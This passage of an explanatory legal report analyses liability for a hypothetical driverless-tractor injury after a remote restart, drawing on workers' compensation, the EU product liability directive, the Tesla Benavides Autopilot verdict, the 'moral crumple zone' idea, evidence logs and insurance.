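| Worker | Walked up without using the stop switch | The tractor was driverless | Switching it off first |

The supervisor had the last good chance to prevent the injury, but the manufacturer had already determined what the supervisor would see and whether the stop button would work.

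### Claims against the farm and the supervisor

In the United States, workers' compensation usually pays an injured employee's medical bills and part of the lost wages, whoever was at fault. In return, the employee generally cannot sue the employer or a colleague, including the supervisor. Many states exempt at least some small farms from carrying this insurance, so a worker there may have to prove negligence instead.

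To prove negligence, the worker must show that someone owed him a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. Restarting a tractor without identifying the smudge was probably negligent, even after 11 false stops, because waiting would only have delayed the work. The farm may have been negligent too, since nobody told the supervisor that a colleague was on his way.

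Breaking a specific safety rule can increase an employer's liability. In California, an injured employee can receive 50% more compensation if the employer's serious and wilful misconduct caused the injury, and knowingly ignoring the operator rule might qualify. In a quick review, Deffebach (2020, *Cal-OSHA Regulatory Landscape*) found no similar rule in other states, so lawyers there would have to argue from general duties and codes of practice.

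In Britain, an injured worker could sue the farm, which is responsible for its employees' negligence at work. British law also treats an employer as negligent if a defect in equipment it provided injures an employee and the defect was someone else's fault, such as the manufacturer's. The farm's insurer would then pay the worker and could try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

If the tractor had hit a walker instead, workers' compensation would not apply. The walker could sue the farm, the supervisor and the manufacturer, even though their conduct would be the same in both cases.

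### Europe's new product liability law

Under product liability, the worker can claim against the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) updates these rules for products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The directive covers tractors, which most of the Machinery Regulation does not.

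Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on the tractor or on a remote server. A company that supplied the detection software could therefore be liable alongside the tractor maker. A digital service also counts as a component if the machine needs it for one of its functions and the manufacturer controls it. This could include a remote image-review service. However, European Union product liability rules do not cover services themselves, so it is unclear how a court would treat a human reviewer's mistake.

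A product is defective if it is less safe than the public is entitled to expect or the law requires. Warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Courts must also consider foreseeable misuse, including misuse caused by a machinery user's "lack of concentration". That would probably include pressing "resume" out of habit, as under the Machinery Regulation. The worker would still have to convince the court that the public is entitled to expect a safer restart procedure.

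If the court agrees, the supervisor's mistake does not reduce the compensation the manufacturer owes the worker. The worker's own negligence can reduce it, so he might receive less because he did not use the stop switch. National law determines whether the manufacturer can recover part of the compensation from the farm.

Proving the defect is hard for someone who has never seen the software. Once the worker has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose what it has. The court must presume a defect in any of these situations, though the manufacturer can try to disprove it:

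- The manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of injury.
- An obvious malfunction caused the injury.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the worker has shown that a defect is likely.

The tractor in this hypothetical case did what its designers intended, so the worker could not point to an obvious malfunction. If the machine had been a driverless combine, he could argue that the manufacturer broke the Machinery Regulation by allowing a restart without a proper view of the working area. Because it was a tractor, he would probably have to rely on arguments about disclosure and technical complexity.

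Following a standard would not fully protect the manufacturer either. Happich and colleagues report that an industry workshop in early 2024 found the test specifications then in ISO 18497 insufficient for bringing autonomous farm machines safely to market. They also say it is still unclear how liability should be divided between tractor and implement makers, and they call for a "responsibility map". Under the new directive, each maker could be liable for the full amount if defects in both products caused the injury.

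Tractors already on the market stay under the 1985 rules, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* warns that a later substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. A company that fits a driverless kit without the tractor maker's consent could then count as the manufacturer of the modified tractor. It would not be liable if it could prove that the defect was in a part the kit did not affect.

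Countries have been slow to pass the necessary national laws. By 3 November 2026, only Hungary and Croatia had finished, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026). Great Britain keeps its own law, based on the 1985 rules. Its Law Commission has proposed treating software as a product, but the consultation runs until January 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

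The European Commission also withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. Liability outside the harmonised rules therefore still depends on national law (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*), so a negligence claim against the supervisor could succeed in one country and fail in another.

### How a Florida jury divided the blame

American product liability is mostly state law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026) describes two tests that Florida courts use for a defect: whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect in foreseeable use, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. The injured tractor worker would have a good argument under the second test, because a longer horn blast would cost little and Sabanto already disables its resume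 button when the front camera is not streaming.

The best-known road case concerns a crash in Key Largo on 25 April 2019. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone, bent down to look for it and drove through an intersection at about 62 mph. His car hit a parked SUV, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo, who were standing nearby. Benavides Leon died and Angulo was badly injured.

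In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* lists Tesla's compensation payments as $19.5 million to Benavides Leon's estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. If that $42.6 million is 33% of the loss, the full loss was about $129 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so Tesla owes almost six times its share of the compensation in total. McGee had already settled a separate claim (Fortune, 2025).

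The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, monitored their attention with a camera, and made the car brake for obstacles outside its lane. A tractor maker could face similar claims that it should have enforced operating limits, guarded against careless restarts, and made the machine stop for people beside the implement.

McGee admitted that he had not been driving safely, but Judge Beth Bloom ruled before the trial that this did not automatically make him solely responsible, partly because he had expected Autopilot to avoid a collision (Stempel, *Tesla Fails to End Florida Lawsuit Over Fatal Model S Crash*, 2025). Marketing also shapes such expectations. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* cites a 2016 Tesla video that said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons".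 A lawyer for the injured farmworker would look for similar promises, such as the Deere manager's suggestion that farmers go home and sleep while the tractor works.

The verdict is not final, because Tesla appealed after Bloom refused to overturn it in February 2026 (Insurance Journal, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and its allies argue that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, and that no car sold in 2019 would have prevented the crash. The victims' side replies that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). On 9 November, Tesla was still asking the appeal court to set the verdict aside (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

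One verdict does not establish a standard way to divide liability. In 2023, two California juries found Tesla not liable for Autopilot crashes in cases brought by occupants of the cars or their families. Florida lawmakers also considered a bill to protect makers of driver-assistance systems from such claims, but Electrek reports that it died in committee in March 2026.

### What would differ on a farm

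Pressing "resume" without checking is harder to excuse than McGee's mistake, because the tractor's supervisor could have left it standing until morning, while McGee had seconds to react. But the supervisor depended on a picture that the manufacturer's system had chosen, whereas McGee could have seen the danger by looking up. The supervisor also used the "resume" button for its intended purpose, while McGee was pressing the accelerator as he looked for his phone. A jury could therefore reasonably put more than a third of the blame on the tractor maker.

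The worker might still receive less than the victims in Key Largo. Florida juries can assign blame to an employer even if workers' compensation law protects it from being sued, and each defendant pays only its own share. If the jury blamed the farm and its supervisor for 67% of the $1 million loss and the manufacturer for 33%, the manufacturer would owe $330,000. The worker could not sue the farm for the other $670,000. Workers' compensation would cover some of it, but not his pain and suffering. Under the new European rules, the manufacturer of a defective tractor could owe him the full €1 million, though his own negligence could reduce that amount.

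### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes accidents in which a person with limited control takes the blame for a failure of a complex system. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. In these accidents, blaming the person protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that should have kept running, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room didn't directly display the cooling water level in a critical tank, and the indirect reading the operators relied on was wrong. She finds a similar problem in the certification of aircraft autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when a handover ends in a crash, only the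 pilot seems to have failed.

The hypothetical accident fits this pattern. The tractor stopped for dust, prompted the supervisor for a decision and followed it. The manufacturer could truthfully say that every part worked as designed, so only the supervisor would appear to have failed. A news report the next morning would probably mention the supervisor's button press before anyone had examined the camera, the caption or how long the horn sounded.

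Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. The software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, and the car's built-in Volvo emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving. Prosecutors charged the safety driver but not Uber. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

However, the police believed that the safety driver had been streaming a television show. People who supervise machines make choices, so it would be wrong to treat them all as victims of bad design. The tractor's supervisor had no deadline and could have phoned the colleague. If a poor app excused every careless restart, supervisors would have less reason to look closely at the next picture.

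Elish writes about public blame, not legal liability. She does not argue that operators are never at fault, and she accepts that moral crumple zones don't form in every automated system. Her counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. By the time the accidents became public, months of investigation had traced them to a software error, so the technicians largely escaped blame. The Benavides verdict also shows that a jury can find fault with others even when the driver was obviously careless.

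In this accident, the supervisor is responsible for restarting without identifying the smudge, and the manufacturer is responsible for making that so easy. If the picture had been sharp and recent, with the worker plainly visible, the supervisor would bear most of the blame. If it had been taken before the worker reached the cultivator, blaming the supervisor for missing him would be unfair, because the supervisor could not have seen him even by looking carefully.

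### What the logs must show

A log that records only "Resume pressed, 9:44 pm" would make the supervisor look at fault. The court also needs to know what the supervisor saw and what the machine had detected.

| Record | What it would settle | Who probably holds it |
|---|---|---|
| The picture as it appeared on the phone, and when the camera took it | Whether the supervisor could have seen the worker | Manufacturer |
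| Pictures from the other cameras | Whether the system had a better view but did not send it | Manufacturer |
| Detection scores and stopping thresholds | Whether the software had noticed a possible person | Manufacturer or software supplier |
| Earlier alerts and responses | How many false stops came before this one | Manufacturer |
| Times of the button press, horn and first movement | How much warning the worker had | Manufacturer |
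| Software version, settings and repairs | Whether an update or adjustment changed the machine's behaviour | Manufacturer and dealer |
| Messages and work plans | Whether the supervisor knew about the fuel delivery | Farm |

The clocks on the phone, the server and the tractor must also be synchronized. A person walks 30 m in 20 seconds, so if the clocks differ by 20 seconds, the records could show the worker beside the cultivator when he was still crossing the field.

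The manufacturer holds most of this evidence and has an interest in how the court reads it. In the Benavides case, the plaintiffs had an outside expert recover crash data from the car's computer after Tesla said it could not find them. In another fatal crash case, a Florida judge recommended penalties against Tesla for failing to share evidence as required, including a jury instruction that would count against the company (Minsky, *Fla. Judge Backs Sanctions Against Tesla In Fatal Crash Suit*, 2026).

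Under the new European directive, courts must presume a defect if a machine lacks the logging equipment that the law requires. This presumption helps less with tractors, because the Machinery Regulation's logging rules do not cover them. Even where those rules apply, manufacturers must keep safety data for only one year, while an injured person has three years to sue. Within days of the accident, the worker's lawyer should therefore ask the manufacturer, the dealer and the farm in writing to preserve their records. The farm should also save its own screenshots and messages.

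### Insurance and terms of use

A farm may need several kinds of insurance for one driverless tractor. Workers' compensation or employers' liability insurance covers employees, while general farm liability insurance usually covers visitors and neighbours. Motor insurance may also apply, but two European Court of Justice cases show how uncertain its scope is.

In 2014, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that compulsory motor insurance could cover a Slovenian farm accident in which a tractor reversing a trailer knocked a man off a ladder. In 2017, it ruled that this insurance did not cover an accident in Portugal, where a parked tractor powering a sprayer slid down a hillside and killed a vineyard worker. The court's reason was that the tractor was being used as a source of power and not as transport. A tractor pulling a cultivator is used as both, so two insurers could each argue that the other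 should pay.

Under British law, the insurer of a self-driving car pays the victim first and can then claim from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer. The victim doesn't have to wait while companies argue over the logs. The scheme covers roads and other public places, so it would not help a worker in a private field, but farm insurers could offer the same arrangement in their policies.

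The American Property Casualty Insurance Association, whose members hold almost 63% of the country's property and casualty market, has sided with the manufacturer in the Benavides appeal by joining the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief. In it, the groups warn against making manufacturers pay for every injury that involves their products. If courts apply that argument to tractors, farms and their insurers will pay more of the cost of a mistaken restart.

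Manufacturers can also try to pass responsibility to the farm through their instructions and contracts, as Sabanto does for its override. These documents could help show that the supervisor knew the risk, but the injured worker never agreed to them. Under the new European directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person.

A clear warning may also fail if people cannot easily find it. Bloomberg Law's *Tesla Autopilot Suit Over Fatal Florida Crash Goes to Trial* (2025) reports that the warnings in Tesla's manual seemed unambiguous, but the judge let a claim about them go to trial, partly because they might have been too hard to access. A warning beside the "resume" button would therefore protect a tractor maker better than a paragraph in a long licence agreement.

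Contract terms matter more for the farm's own losses, because the European directive does not cover property used only for work. Compensation for a wrecked cultivator or a late harvest therefore depends on the contract and other national law. The farm should also check for an indemnity clause, which could require it to repay the manufacturer for a worker's claim. Before the first driverless job, the farm should send the contract terms to its insurer and ask for written confirmation that the policy covers remote restarts, night work and any indemnity the farm has promised.
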